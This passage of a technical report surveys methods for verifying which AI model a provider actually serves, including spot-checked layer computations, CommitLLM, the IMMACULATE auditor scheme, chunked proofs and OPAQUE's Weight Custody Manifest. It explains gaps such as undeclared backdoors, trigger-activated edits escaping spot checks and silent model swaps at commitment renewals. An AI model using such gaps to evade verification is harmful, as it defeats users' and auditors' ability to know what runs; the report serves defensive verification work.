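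aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

Here aⱼ is the value being checked, the aᵢ are its inputs, the wᵢⱼ are the weights and φ is the layer's activation function. If the inputs are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.5 and −0.25, and φ leaves positive numbers unchanged, the result should be 0.75, so a server that recorded 0.9 would fail. If the value is correct, the client picks one of its inputs at random, checks that too, and continues back to the first layer. The client starts at the output because different models mostly diverge in the later layers, so a check at a random place could easily miss the difference.

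The check takes milliseconds instead of minutes. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, it caught every substitution between models that behaved very differently. But the security argument covers only substantial differences in behaviour, so the method offers no assurance against an undeclared backdoor. The check also reveals some of the weights and internal values to the client.

CommitLLM, from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the company LambdaClass, is a similar compromise for models with public weights. The provider commits to a record of its work while serving the model normally, and the client can audit that record later on an ordinary processor. Recording added 12–14% overhead in tests on three 8-bit models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A routine audit of the largest took 1.3 milliseconds per token, or 1.3 seconds for a 1,000-token answer.

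An auditor can also pose as a customer. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider commits to its full-precision model and, with every answer, to the scores that led to each token. The auditor sends an ordinary request, reveals its identity only after the answer arrives, and asks for proof. The provider doesn't know in advance which customer is the auditor, so it can't give honest answers only to the auditor. Recording the scores takes about a kilobyte per token.

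In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divide each answer's computation into chunks, commit to the values passed between them, and prove only some of the chunks. For a model with 1.1 billion parameters, proving seven of the 47 chunks took 22% as long as proving all of them.

Checking a few chunks, like spot-checking training, catches large changes more reliably than small ones. An undeclared edit to one layer might affect a single chunk, and a random choice of seven would include that chunk at most 15% of the time. The auditor can ask about more answers, but catching an edit that has no effect until a trigger appears may take a great many checks.

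### Attested serving and the Weight Custody Manifest

An enclave can attest to the program that serves a model and the weights it loads. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells enclave-based computing, published a format for controlling this process, called the Weight Custody Manifest. OPAQUE designed it for labs that let customers run confidential models on their own machines. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by an OPAQUE executive, describes the steps:

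1. The lab and the operator of a key service sign a manifest, which identifies the weights and lists the approved serving software and the required hardware evidence.
2. The customer receives the weights in encrypted form.
3. The serving program asks the key service for a single-use challenge. It returns a hardware report that covers the challenge, the program's own measurement and a temporary public key.
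4. If everything matches the manifest, the key service encrypts the model's key so that only this program can read it.
5. The program has to renew its permission regularly. If it doesn't, it must stop serving and erase the key.

The public demonstration runs as an ordinary Python program, with synthetic hardware evidence and a placeholder key. It released the key for the approved software and withheld it when the measurement changed. The test suite passed all 91 checks, but these also use synthetic certificates and don't verify any GPU evidence. They show that the software applies the rules correctly but don't show that the hardware protects the weights.

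OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). Even on real hardware, a stolen chip key would let an attacker forge the report.

The manifest can stop a customer from loading the weights into unapproved software, but it can't restrict the lab, which keeps its own copy and can run anything on its servers. To give users evidence of what the lab is running, the serving program would have to sign each answer with a key named in the hardware report. The report would also have to cover any adapters and the system prompt, or the lab could change the model's behaviour without changing the measurement.

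### From the answer back to the training record

FlashProve gives no evidence about how the lab trained the committed model. If the lab inserted a backdoor before committing to the model, an answer containing insecure code would still have a valid proof, because the committed model did produce it. The other serving checks have the same limit.

To trace an answer back to the model's training, the verifier has to know that the served model came from M. In the Maverick test, proving this would take at least two more records, one for the compression to 4 bits and one for the conversion to whole numbers. A third party did the compression, so it would have to supply the compression record.

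If the weights are public, a verifier can repeat both conversions and recompute Sable's commitment, which is an ordinary Merkle root. FlashProve's commitment hides the weights, so the lab would have to help the verifier check that the commitment was made from the converted file. If the weights are secret, the lab would need a zero-knowledge proof of the conversions, or an attested program that performs them and reports the original and final commitments.

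The lab also has to renew this link whenever it makes a new FlashProve commitment. A service that proved a billion requests a day would use up about 60 commitments daily. Without evidence that each one contains the same weights as the last, the lab could replace the model at any renewal and still produce valid proofs.
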